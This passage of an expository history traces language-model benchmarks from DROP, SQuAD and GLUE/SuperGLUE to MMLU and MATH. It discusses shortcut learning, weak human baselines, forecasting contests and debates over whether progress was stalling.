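DROP, which Dua and colleagues released in March 2019, combined reading with simple calculation. Its 96,567 questions require a system to find several facts in a paragraph and then add, subtract, count, compare or sort them. In one example, a painting sells for $16.3 million, above its $12 million estimate, and the system must work out the difference. The answer, $4.3 million, does not appear in the text, and BiDAF selected "$16.3 million" instead. The workers who wrote the questions could submit only those that BiDAF got wrong.

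BERT's F1 score on DROP, a 2019 reading test, was 32.7%, more than 50 points below its SQuAD result. Dua and colleagues answered 560 of the DROP questions themselves and scored 96.4%.

Much of the fall in BERT's score came from its answer format, so 33% does not mean that it understood only a third of what it read. BERT could only mark a span of the passage, while about 62% of the answers in the development set were numbers, which often have to be calculated. It scored 14.8% on these and 70.1% on questions whose answer was a single span. The reading was also harder, since even 70.1% was well below BERT's SQuAD score.

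The researchers' own system, NAQANet, could also count, add and subtract. It gave each number in the paragraph a plus, a minus or a zero, and ordinary software calculated the total. For the painting, it would need a plus for 16.3 million and a minus for 12 million. NAQANet scored 47.0% overall. It did far better than BERT on numbers but worse on single spans, which suggested combining the two approaches. In August 2019, *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* presented a system with a separate strategy for each type of answer.

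### 2018 and 2019 on the old test and the new ones

The best F1 scores on the leaderboard at the end of each year were:

| Year | SQuAD 1.1 | Gain in points | SQuAD 2.0 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 80.4% | | | |
| 2017 | 88.2% | 7.8 | | |
| 2018 | 93.2% | 5.0 | 86.1% | 19.9 (since May) |
| 2019 | 95.1% | 1.9 | 92.4% | 6.3 |
| 2020 | 95.4% | 0.3 | 93.0% | 0.6 |

SQuAD 2.0 shows much faster progress in reading in 2018 and 2019 than SQuAD 1.1, on which progress seems to have slowed every year and nearly stopped by 2020. BERT alone raised the record by 5.1 points on SQuAD 2.0 but only 1.5 on SQuAD 1.1. Gains on SQuAD 2.0 were also larger relative to the remaining error. In 2019, the record error fell by 45% on SQuAD 2.0 and by 28% on SQuAD 1.1.

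By the end of 2019, SQuAD 1.1 had little left to measure. The record F1 was within 5 points of 100%, and when Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 of the development questions in 2016, they found that 6% had a doubtful official answer or more than one right answer. Researchers had also moved to SQuAD 2.0, which Stanford had made the main test. Stanford's leaderboard lists fewer than ten entries from 2020 for SQuAD 1.1 and more than forty for SQuAD 2.0.

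In early 2018, SQuAD 1.1 made systems look better at reading than they were, and over the next two years it made their improvement look smaller than it was. SQuAD 2.0 postponed the second problem only until 2020, when its scores also nearly stopped rising. Some of its official answers were doubtful too, since the researchers found that 7 of a sample of 100 questions marked unanswerable had answers.

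## GLUE and SuperGLUE from 2018 to 2021

The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) combines nine English language tests into a single score. Its makers wanted to reward more general ability, because a system built for one test, such as SQuAD, could be useless for any other. They released GLUE in spring 2018, and systems passed its human baseline in little more than a year. The makers then released SuperGLUE, a set of harder tests, and within five months a system scored within a point of the human baseline.

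### Nine tasks in one score

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) took all nine of its tasks from existing datasets. Each item is a sentence or a pair of sentences, and the system chooses a label or, in one task, rates how similar two sentences are. In one item from RTE (recognising textual entailment), a news report says that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The system must decide whether this implies that "Christopher Reeve had an accident". He did have one, but the report doesn't imply it, so the answer is no.

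The table compares the best system Wang and colleagues tested for the launch, BERT from six months later, and the people Nangia and Bowman (2019) tested for *Human vs. Muppet*.

| Task | What the system must decide | Training examples | Launch system | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | 33.6 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 67,000 | 90.4 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
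| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 81.2 | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 7,000 | 73.3 | 87.1 | 92.7 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 | 73.7 | 80.7 | 70.0 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or neither | 393,000 | 74.3 | 86.3 | 92.4 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 108,000 | 79.8 | 92.7 | 91.2 |
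| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 2,500 | 58.9 | 70.1 | 93.6 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 634 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 95.9 |
| **GLUE score** | | | **70.0** | **80.5** | **87.1** |

Most of these scores are percentages of correct answers. CoLA's score is a correlation, on which guessing gets 0. Tasks with two measures get the average of both. All nine tasks count equally, so WNLI, with 146 test items, affects the GLUE score as much as QQP, with 391,000.

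### Pretraining and the rise from 70 to 88

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Network with no pretraining beyond single words | 63.9 |
| April 2018 | Best launch system, using ELMo | 70.0 |
| June 2018 | GPT, OpenAI | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT, Google | 80.5 |
| May 2019 | MT-DNN, Microsoft | 83.9 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |
| Late July 2019 | RoBERTa, Facebook | 88.5 |
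| | Human baseline | 87.1 |

The systems in this table differ mainly in how much they had learned before training on GLUE's examples. The first network began with previously learned numbers for single words and had to learn from the task examples how words combine. ELMo was a separate network that had already learned to predict words in a large collection of text. The launch system used ELMo's output as its input, so the numbers for "board" could differ between "room and board" and "he nailed boards across the windows". The layers on top of ELMo still had no prior training.

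OpenAI pretrained all of GPT and then adjusted all of it to each task, a step called fine-tuning. GPT processed text from left to right, so its representation of a word could not use later words in the sentence, while BERT used the words on both sides. Devlin and colleagues reported that the smaller version of BERT, which was the same size as GPT and had nearly the same design, averaged 79.6 on the eight tasks other than WNLI, compared with 75.1 for GPT.

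Pretraining made the most obvious difference on tasks with few training examples. On RTE, which had only 2,500, early systems scored around 56%, hardly better than guessing, and GPT did no better. BERT scored 70%, and by July 2019 the best systems scored 86%. Wang and colleagues had included small tasks in GLUE partly because they expected these to make systems without pretraining uncompetitive.

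RoBERTa's result suggested that BERT's design could score higher with better training. In *RoBERTa* (2019), Liu, Ott and colleagues repeated BERT's pretraining with different settings and amounts of text. They found that Google had "significantly undertrained" the network, and that with better training it could match or beat every model published since. They trained on much more text and dropped one of BERT's two pretraining exercises, judging whether one sentence followed another. According to *UPB at SemEval-2020 Task 6* (2020), RoBERTa's GLUE score was 0.1 points above XLNet's. RoBERTa improved on BERT without a redesign, but because it also used much more text, it does not clearly refute Piekniewski's argument that extra computation alone helped little.

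### How systems passed the human baseline

Nangia and Bowman hired online workers and gave them brief instructions and 20 practice items for each task. Those who got at least 65% right could continue. Five workers labelled each of up to 500 test items per task, and for most tasks the majority answer counted. Nangia and Bowman called the resulting human score of 87.1 a conservative estimate. On CoLA, for example, linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study, about five points more than the workers.

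The workers did badly on QQP, partly because Nangia and Bowman did not have the material used to create the dataset and struggled to write short instructions that matched its labels. BERT could learn how the dataset was labelled from 364,000 examples. When the researchers gave it only 1,000 examples per task, its scores fell below people's on both QQP and MRPC.

Systems had been ahead of people on QQP since the launch of GLUE. The network with no pretraining beyond single words scored 71.6 on it, while people scored 70.0 when Nangia and Bowman tested them a year later. Systems can therefore outscore people on a benchmark task without anyone noticing until somebody measures human performance.

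Until spring 2019, by contrast, no system on the leaderboard scored above 65.1% on WNLI, the result of always giving the more common answer. The task's items come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences whose pronouns people can interpret using everyday knowledge, and experts wrote them to avoid simple statistical clues. Some researchers suggested that the task was broken, but people got 95.9% right.

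Because GLUE weights all tasks equally, the failure on WNLI had a large effect. In May 2019, MT-DNN was 3.2 points behind people on GLUE. WNLI alone put it 3.4 points behind, so on the other eight tasks together it was already roughly level with people. Researchers then found a way to generate extra training sentences for WNLI, and the best WNLI score rose to 90.4%. The improvement was about 37 more correct answers, but it adds 2.8 points to a GLUE score, more than twice XLNet's lead over people.

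GLUE also included a harder diagnostic test that did not count towards the score. Experts wrote its 1,100 items to check particular points of grammar, logic and knowledge. Bowman (2020), in *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, gives two examples that look almost the same. "I ate pizza with olives" implies "I ate olives", but "I ate pizza with some friends" does not imply "I ate some friends". Guessing scores about 0 on this test, and people scored 80. No system tested for GLUE's launch scored above 28. In mid-2019, when systems had passed people on GLUE's main score, the best system scored 42 on the diagnostic test.

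### Choosing tasks that BERT could not do

In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but systems at the time could not. They put out a public call and received about 30 proposals, some of which they ruled out because of licences or complicated formats. For the rest, they compared BERT with people and removed tasks that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without extensive training. Eight tasks remained, including RTE and a new version of the pronoun task, called WSC.

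Wang and colleagues also published scores for some of the tasks they rejected, so readers can see the effect of the selection. The BERT model in the table had extra training on related data for four of the tasks they kept.

| Task | What the system must decide | BERT | People | Gap | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 64.3 | 100.0 | 35.7 | Yes |
| COPA | Which of two events is the likelier cause or effect | 73.8 | 100.0 | 26.2 | Yes |
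| ReCoRD | Which name is missing from a statement about a news article | 71.7 | 91.5 | 19.8 | Yes |
| MultiRC | Which of several answers about a paragraph are right | 47.1 | 66.9 | 19.8 | Yes |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 79.0 | 93.6 | 14.6 | Yes |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 69.5 | 80.0 | 10.5 | Yes |
| BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes or no | 79.0 | 89.0 | 10.0 | Yes |
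| CB | Whether a speaker believes a clause they have used | 87.6 | 97.4 | 9.8 | Yes |
| Query Well-Formedness | Whether a search query is a proper question | 82.3 | 88.4 | 6.1 | No |
| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing | Whether a description fits a word or phrase | 55.0 | 60.2 | 5.2 | No |
| GAP | Which of two people a pronoun refers to, if either | 91.0 | 94.9 | 3.9 | No |
| Quora Insincere Questions | Whether a question is sincere | 67.2 | 66.7 | −0.5 | No |
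| PAWS-Wiki | Whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same | 91.9 | 84.0 | −7.9 | No |
| Empathetic Reactions | How much empathy and distress a text expresses | 50.0 | 40.0 | −10.0 | No |

On the eight tasks that made up SuperGLUE, BERT averaged 71.5 and people 89.8, a gap of 18.3 points. Across all fourteen tasks in the table, the gap would have been about 10 points. (The average mixes different kinds of score, as GLUE's does.)

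SuperGLUE's makers looked for tasks on which existing systems scored low, so the low scores at launch are not evidence that systems had got worse or that their GLUE scores had been false. Any successor benchmark chosen this way will start with a large gap between systems and humans, however good the systems are.

Some of the later rise in scores also comes from how the tasks were selected. Suppose BERT and a newer model are equally good. Each scores 90% on half of all possible tasks and 70% on the other half, with chance determining which tasks fall in which half for each model. If the test makers keep only tasks on which BERT scores 70%, the newer model will score 90% on about half of them and 70% on the rest. Its average will be 80%, which raises the record by ten points even though the newer model is no better than BERT overall.

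Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect on SuperGLUE was probably smaller than in this example. But part of the initial gap came from using BERT as the comparison. Wang and colleagues list better published results from other systems on five of the eight tasks, which would have raised the average by 2.3 points. On WSC, BERT scored slightly below the 65.1% achieved by always giving the more common answer. If the method that had just worked on WNLI had also reached 90.4% on WSC, the average would have risen by another 3.3 points. Together, these methods, all cited in the SuperGLUE paper, might have closed about 5.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, though no single system combined them.

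### Level with people again

| Date | System | SuperGLUE score | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT with extra training | 71.5 | −18.3 |
| Summer 2019 | RoBERTa, Facebook | 84.6 | −5.2 |
| October 2019 | T5, Google | 88.9 | −0.9 |
| January 2021 | T5 + Meena, Google | 90.2 | +0.4 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa, Microsoft | 90.3 | +0.5 |

RoBERTa gained 13 points in a few months, far more than the 5.6 points that combining older methods could have added. T5 then nearly closed the gap to human performance. It handled every task by taking in text and producing text, so it answered even a yes-or-no question by writing a word. This let one network learn many tasks together without a separate output layer for each.

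SuperGLUE scores rose by more than 17 points in the first five months, then took about fifteen months to rise another 1.4. A single model first averaged at least 90% in January 2021. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* had asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether this would happen by May 2020, and their median estimate was a 90% chance.

AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) concluded that language processing was advancing faster than the benchmarks used to test it, though a curve like this could have prompted another round of claims about a plateau. The report also concluded that SuperGLUE might need a harder replacement, as GLUE had, and noted that DeBERTa had passed people on the average score but not on every task.

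### Shortcuts and weak human baselines

One explanation for such fast saturation is that systems found easier ways to answer the questions than understanding them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, investigated this for tasks like MNLI, in which a system decides whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that systems relied on three rules of thumb:

- *Lexical overlap*: a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails for "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "the judge thanked the lawyer".
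- *Subsequence*: a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "the coach near the players shouted" and "the players shouted".
- *Constituent*: a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit inside it. This fails for "if the train arrived, the guard whistled" and "the train arrived".

These rules give the right answer for common kinds of sentence, so an ordinary test may not reveal that a system is using them. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a test with many items on which the rules fail. After training on MNLI, BERT did very poorly on HANS, although even its smaller version was right about 84% of the time on MNLI. This is strong evidence that the MNLI score overstated BERT's grasp of grammar, because the items in HANS isolate the suspected mistake.

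The human baselines are another reason for doubt. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues questioned claims that models had surpassed people at language understanding. They explain that SuperGLUE's human score combined results from different studies. The original makers of four tasks had measured human performance in their own ways, and SuperGLUE's makers tested people on the other four. For three of those, they used 100 test items per task and took the majority answer of five workers.

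With so few items, the result depends a good deal on which ones the researchers picked. People got 89% right on BoolQ, with a margin of error of about ±6 points for 100 items. The BoolQ error alone makes the average over eight tasks uncertain by nearly 0.8 points, more than DeBERTa's lead of 0.5. Taking a majority vote also raises the human score above that of a typical individual, while brief training lowers it, so the baseline could be too high or too low. The January 2021 result is best described as a tie with a particular group of paid workers.

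Ambiguous items may also have helped the systems. Bowman pointed out in his 2020 talk that people often disagree about the answers in popular language datasets and that some questions are a matter of opinion. The official answer to such an item is the most common one. A model trained on thousands of examples may predict the majority opinion better than any one person does, without understanding the sentence any better. Consistent with this, Nangia and Bowman found that the gap between people and BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2 on items where all five workers agreed, though selecting items this way could itself favour the workers.

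GLUE's name encouraged people to read more into these scores. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) objected that the field treated GLUE and SuperGLUE as general markers of progress, assuming that success at their particular tasks was a step towards full language understanding. Bowman, who helped build both benchmarks, had already told AI Index in 2019 that researchers were solving hard tests "just about as fast as we can dream them up", but that nobody had solved language understanding "in any satisfying way".

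### Progress that critics understated

Two years later, in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) accepted that hype was a serious problem but argued that the critics had overcorrected. He thought many researchers now described current systems as much weaker than they were, often by citing failures of older ones. This could make them less credible to people who saw the systems working, and leave society badly prepared for more capable AI.

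His main example was Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment with misleading sentences in SQuAD. Researchers went on citing it as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although it predated BERT and the other pretrained models. Later models had done much better on the same items:

| Model | Ordinary SQuAD questions (F1) | Worst of several misleading sentences | One misleading sentence at random |
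|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT (smaller version), 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet (smaller version), 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

From 2017 to 2019, the shortfall from a perfect score fell by 42% on the ordinary questions and by about half on both misleading versions. This suggests that the newer models had not merely become better at exploiting patterns in SQuAD, because the misleading sentences should then have kept causing errors about as often. But even XLNet still lost 20 points on the harsher version, compared with 13 for people in Jia and Liang's original experiment.

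Bowman also measured how far criticism lagged behind the models. He randomly sampled ten papers analysing pretrained language models from a 2021 conference. Five of them studied only BERT, and none included a model released after summer 2019. The typical delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. Readers of the literature at that point would therefore compare the successes of the newest models with the failures of much older ones. On SuperGLUE's pronoun task, for instance, BERT did slightly worse than always choosing the more common answer, while DeBERTa got 96% right.

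That jump does not fairly measure average progress, because SuperGLUE's designers kept the pronoun task when BERT was failing at it. But the jump is hard to attribute to the rules of thumb that McCoy and colleagues found, since the Winograd sentences were meant to exclude such clues.

The diagnostic items offer a cleaner comparison because they were written before BERT existed. To test for one common shortcut, two simple programs were trained to answer from only the second sentence of each pair, and both did little better than chance. On SuperGLUE's version of these items, BERT with extra training was 39 points behind people in 2019. By mid-2020, according to Bowman's talk, T5 was 10 points behind. The talk also cited a study in which the larger version of BERT relied on brittle shortcuts much less than the smaller one, so the weakness McCoy and colleagues exposed was already shrinking as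 models grew.

These findings are compatible with the evidence of shortcuts. HANS and the weak baselines show that systems understood less at a given moment than their scores suggested, but the diagnostic items and the misleading sentences show that the systems were improving quickly, even where the usual shortcuts did not help. A researcher in 2021 would have overestimated the models by taking "superhuman" scores at face value and underestimated them by relying on studies of BERT.

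Bowman warned against reading much into low scores on tests made from a model's own mistakes. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores zero, and similar models will also do badly. SuperGLUE's makers had selected whole tasks rather than single items, so the distortion was milder. He suggested that any report of a failure state what kind of model had failed, whether much better ones existed, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one.

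Hard tasks were becoming more difficult to find. In 2020 Bowman doubted that anyone could soon build another benchmark in the style of GLUE, and asked whether models were improving faster than researchers could write tests for them. One of his suggestions was to build tests with at least 100,000 difficult items on which people agreed more than 99% of the time. With 100,000 items, a rise from 99.0% to 99.2% would mean 200 more correct answers, enough to tell two nearly perfect models apart. He thought building such a test was possible but would be slow, expensive and risky.

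## Claims of a limit from 2019 to 2023, and the broader language tests

While language systems were closing in on SuperGLUE's human baseline, new warnings of a limit came from Facebook's head of AI in 2019, a science journalist in 2020, Gary Marcus in 2022 and, in a milder form, the AI Index in 2021 and 2023. Over the same period, researchers released much broader tests, many drawn from exams and competitions, and language models improved on two of these tests far faster than professional forecasters expected.

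### What an experiment could cost

Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice-president for AI, told Wired that rising costs would at some point make the field "hit the wall", and that in many ways it already had (Knight, 2019). He said the cost of the leading experiments was going up tenfold every year, and that one experiment might already cost seven figures in dollars. He thought the cost would never reach nine or ten figures, because "nobody can afford that".

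He had made the case more cautiously in July. He expected companies to keep using more computation and benefiting from it, but more slowly, since nobody could keep up a tenfold increase each year (VentureBeat, 2019).

Neither version relied on flat scores. Pesenti told Knight that larger systems tended to work better and handle broader tasks, that language processing had recently progressed a lot, and that the field was "still progressing pretty fast". The limit he described was a cost that nobody would pay, similar to the one Thompson and colleagues calculated for image recognition a year later.

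OpenAI did pay a nine-figure sum to train its language model GPT-4, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 had cost more than $100 million. Pesenti's forecast of slower growth was more accurate. At tenfold growth a year, an experiment that cost $1 million to $10 million in 2019 would have cost $1 billion to $10 billion in 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4. If GPT-4's true cost was not far above Altman's figure, costs rose only 10 to 100 times in those three years, or about two to five times a year.

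Far more money became available than Pesenti had allowed for. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, estimated that around half a trillion dollars had been invested in the idea that larger systems would lead to general intelligence. That sum covers a whole industry, so it does not show what any one experiment cost.

The price of a given result was also falling. The AI Index reported in 2021 that training a network to 93% accuracy on ImageNet had cost about $1,100 in October 2017 and $7.43 in 2020. A fixed budget therefore bought better results each year.

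### Pruning and image retrieval: a stall that was real

In May 2020 the journal Science published an article by Matthew Hutson about areas of AI where reported progress had disappeared on closer examination. JPT's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* reprints part of it.

Hutson's main example was pruning, which removes unneeded connections from a neural network to reduce computation. Davis Blalock, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues examined 81 pruning methods. Each method's inventors had claimed it was better than others in some way, but they had rarely compared methods properly. When Blalock's team tried to compare them side by side, it found "no clear evidence of performance improvements over a 10-year period". Blalock's supervisor, John Guttag, suggested that the poor comparisons might have caused the stagnation, because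 it is hard to improve something that nobody can measure.

Loss functions are the formulas that define a network's goal during training. Kevin Musgrave of Cornell University compared a dozen of them on equal terms in an image-retrieval task and found that accuracy had not risen since 2006, despite their developers' claims of improvement.

Hutson also described two studies from 2019. One found that six of seven neural networks for recommending products or films did no better than much simpler, older methods once the researchers had carefully adjusted the older methods' settings. The other, a review of search engine algorithms, concluded that the best results dated from 2009.

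How can researchers report improvements for ten years without improving anything? An invented example shows one way. In 2010 a team publishes a method that scores 70%. In 2015 another team publishes a new method that scores 76%, but it also uses a better network and spends much longer adjusting the settings. Later, a third team runs the old method with the 2015 network and equally careful settings:

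| | Network of 2010, little adjustment | Network of 2015, careful adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 70% (published in 2010) | 76% (third team's rerun) |
| New method | | 76% (published in 2015) |

The published record shows a gain of six points, all of it due to the network and the settings. The new method contributed nothing.

A rerun like this is better evidence of a stall than a flat leaderboard. The researchers test every method themselves, so a lack of competitors cannot explain a tie. They also change one factor at a time, while a leaderboard score mixes the effects of the method, the network, the data and the time spent on tuning. A rerun can reveal a stall even where published scores are rising, if the test still leaves room for improvement.

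The evidence for the two main stalls differs in strength. Musgrave tested for improvement directly and found none, whereas Blalock's team found no clear evidence of improvement in published results that may have been too uneven to show any.

Both stalls were also narrow. Musgrave's result concerns only the loss function in an image-retrieval system, and such a system could still improve through a better network. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* cited the findings from Science in a wider argument about whether AI in general was falling short of its promoters' promises, but the findings are weak support for that. In 2018 and 2019, while pruning and loss functions were apparently not improving, systems cut their errors on SQuAD 2.0 and SuperGLUE very quickly.

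### MMLU, MATH and BIG-bench

By 2020 developers were training language models on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and a great many websites. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, pointed out that existing benchmarks covered very little of the specialised knowledge in that material. Their own test, known as MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the American medical licensing exam. An easy one asks how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. (The answer is 76.)

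SuperGLUE kept tasks on which BERT did badly. MMLU covers subjects that people have to study and takes its questions from existing material, so its low starting scores owe less to selecting tasks that models did badly on.

The MMLU researchers also tested models in a new way, called few-shot testing. Systems had learned SuperGLUE's tasks from thousands of training examples, but the researchers showed GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, at most five solved questions from a subject before a new one. GPT-3 had to answer by continuing the text with A, B, C or D.

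| | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | 25.9% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 24.9% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 26.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | 48.9% |
| Online workers without special knowledge | 34.5% |
| Experts (estimate) | 89.8% |

UnifiedQA is a version of Google's T5 trained on other question-and-answer datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the figure for experts subject by subject, rather than testing one group of people. Where they could find results for a real exam, they used the 95th-percentile score, which is about 87% for the medical licensing exam. For the other subjects they made an educated guess.

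The four versions of GPT-3 show how much a conclusion about progress can depend on the test. Increasing the model from 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, made no difference to its MMLU score. Scores improved more steadily with size on SuperGLUE and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Someone who saw only the three smaller models' MMLU scores could have concluded that larger networks had stopped helping, as Piekniewski did from ImageNet in 2018. But the scores were flat because MMLU was too hard for those models, not because it was saturated.

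Even the largest GPT-3 was very uneven. It scored 69% on American foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. It could complete a sentence listing the order of operations in arithmetic, but it answered 3 when given (1 + 1) × 2.

The second test, MATH, was harder still. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and kept 5,000 for testing. In one of the simpler problems, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the model must find how many different pairs he can choose. Three pairs have no yellow marble, three have one and one has two, so the answer is 7. A model has to produce the answer itself, which makes lucky guesses much rarer than on MMLU.

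The best model scored 6.9%. For comparison, six university students each had an hour to solve 20 of the problems by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors. Results from six people on 20 problems give only a rough estimate of human ability.

BIG-bench followed in June 2022. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* says that 442 authors from 132 institutions contributed to it, and that its 204 tasks range from linguistics and physics to childhood development and software. Its makers found that larger models scored higher but still did poorly compared with people. Because so many people contributed tasks, the content didn't depend on any single idea about what language models cannot do. However, an average over 204 very different tasks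 is hard to interpret.

### A forecast of 10³⁵ parameters

Hendrycks and colleagues thought that larger models alone would not solve MATH. They estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, and concluded that the field would need new methods. Two of their results are enough to reproduce the estimate. A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%. Fifteen times as many parameters had therefore added 1.5 points, which means that a tenfold increase adds

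1.5 / log₁₀(15) ≈ 1.28 points

To gain another 33.1 points at that rate, a model would need about 26 more tenfold increases in parameters (33.1 / 1.28 ≈ 26), from 1.5 billion to roughly 10³⁵.

On 30 June 2022 Google released results for Minerva, which scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters. Extending the straight line would have put a model of that size at about 10%.

Google made Minerva by further training PaLM, its largest language model, on a large amount of mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its working before each answer, solved each problem many times, and gave its most common answer. Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore partly right that size alone would not be enough, although Google's additions were fairly simple. One of these, writing out the working first, had lowered accuracy when Hendrycks and colleagues tried it with their own models only a year before.

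The estimate also shows the danger of drawing a straight line through scores near zero, where even a real improvement in ability barely changes the score. The paper's results also suggest that size was not the main obstacle. The GPT-2 models had extra training on more than five million mathematics exercises, and the smallest of them did about as well as a version of GPT-3 that was 130 times larger but had not had that training.

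### What forecasters expected

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who had helped build both MMLU and MATH, wanted to know how fast people expected the scores to rise. In August 2021 he set up a contest on Hypermind, a website where forecasters compete for money, with $5,000 in prizes for each of four tests. About 60 to 70 people predicted the best score any system would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

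| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The actual scores on both MATH and MMLU fell outside the range that the forecasters had given a 90% chance. They had expected a score of 52% on MATH in 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, but Minerva came within two points of that in 2022.

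The contest had weaknesses. The average prize was only about $80 per person for each test, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made the forecasts look too confident. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, an experienced forecasting group that worked without that limit, and it put the chance of a MATH score above 50.3% by 2026 at only about one in four.

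The MATH result also depended on a coincidence, because Google released Minerva on the day the forecasts were for. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The record had barely moved since the test came out in March 2021, although it was more than 90 points below a perfect score, and then it rose by 43 points in a day. Scores on an unsaturated test can therefore stay flat for a long time and then jump without warning, especially when few teams have tried the test.

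Systems did fall short of the forecast on CIFAR-10, which tests a weakness that Marcus had pointed out in 2018. Steinhardt found it worrying that systems' capabilities were improving faster than their robustness.

Some forecasters did much better the next year. By 30 June 2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both well within Steinhardt's own ranges from July 2022. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU score, with a median forecast of 72.5%. Forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reported a median forecast of 40% on one set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the actual result was 40.7%.

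### Marcus's second wall

Three and a half months before Minerva, Marcus returned to his 2018 metaphor in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). His main concern was reliability. He wrote that deep learning worked best when rough answers were good enough. A phone that misses a few photographs of rabbits does little harm, but an error by a driverless car or a medical system can kill someone. He described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, forcing the driver to take over. He also recalled Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and wrote that by 2022 it had not replaced any of them.

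Language models made similar mistakes. Marcus and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead."

Marcus then turned to scaling, the strategy of building larger networks and training them on more data. In 2020 OpenAI had found that language models' word prediction improved in a regular pattern as the models grew. Marcus objected that this pattern was only an observation and might not last, and that predicting words was not the same as understanding them. He thought deep learning was perhaps "already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and cited studies in which larger models improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, or became more fluent without becoming more trustworthy.

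He still proposed combining neural networks with the older, rule-based approach to AI. His best evidence was a 2021 contest to build a program that could play NetHack, a video game that creates a new dungeon each time it is played. A program based entirely on rules and symbols scored three times as much as the best deep-learning entry. The comparison was fair because both kinds of program played under the same conditions, but it covered only one game.

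Flat benchmark scores played almost no part in the essay. Marcus thought the benchmarks were among the biggest problems in AI research, because systems could do well on them without understanding anything. His argument therefore avoids the objection that a saturated test had misled him, but higher scores would not have changed his mind either. He also did not say how to measure "genuine comprehension".

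Marcus's point about reasoning is easier to check. Minerva's result in June showed that a neural network could get much better at competition mathematics within a short time, without a calculator or a separate system of rules. Google had also added mathematical text, written working and repeated attempts, so the result does not show that size alone was enough. But it is evidence against the idea that progress in reasoning had to wait for the combination Marcus wanted.

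The title drew more attention than the argument. Marcus recalled in 2025 that Altman had responded with "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Yann LeCun of Meta joked that cars with AI assistance weren't hitting walls either.

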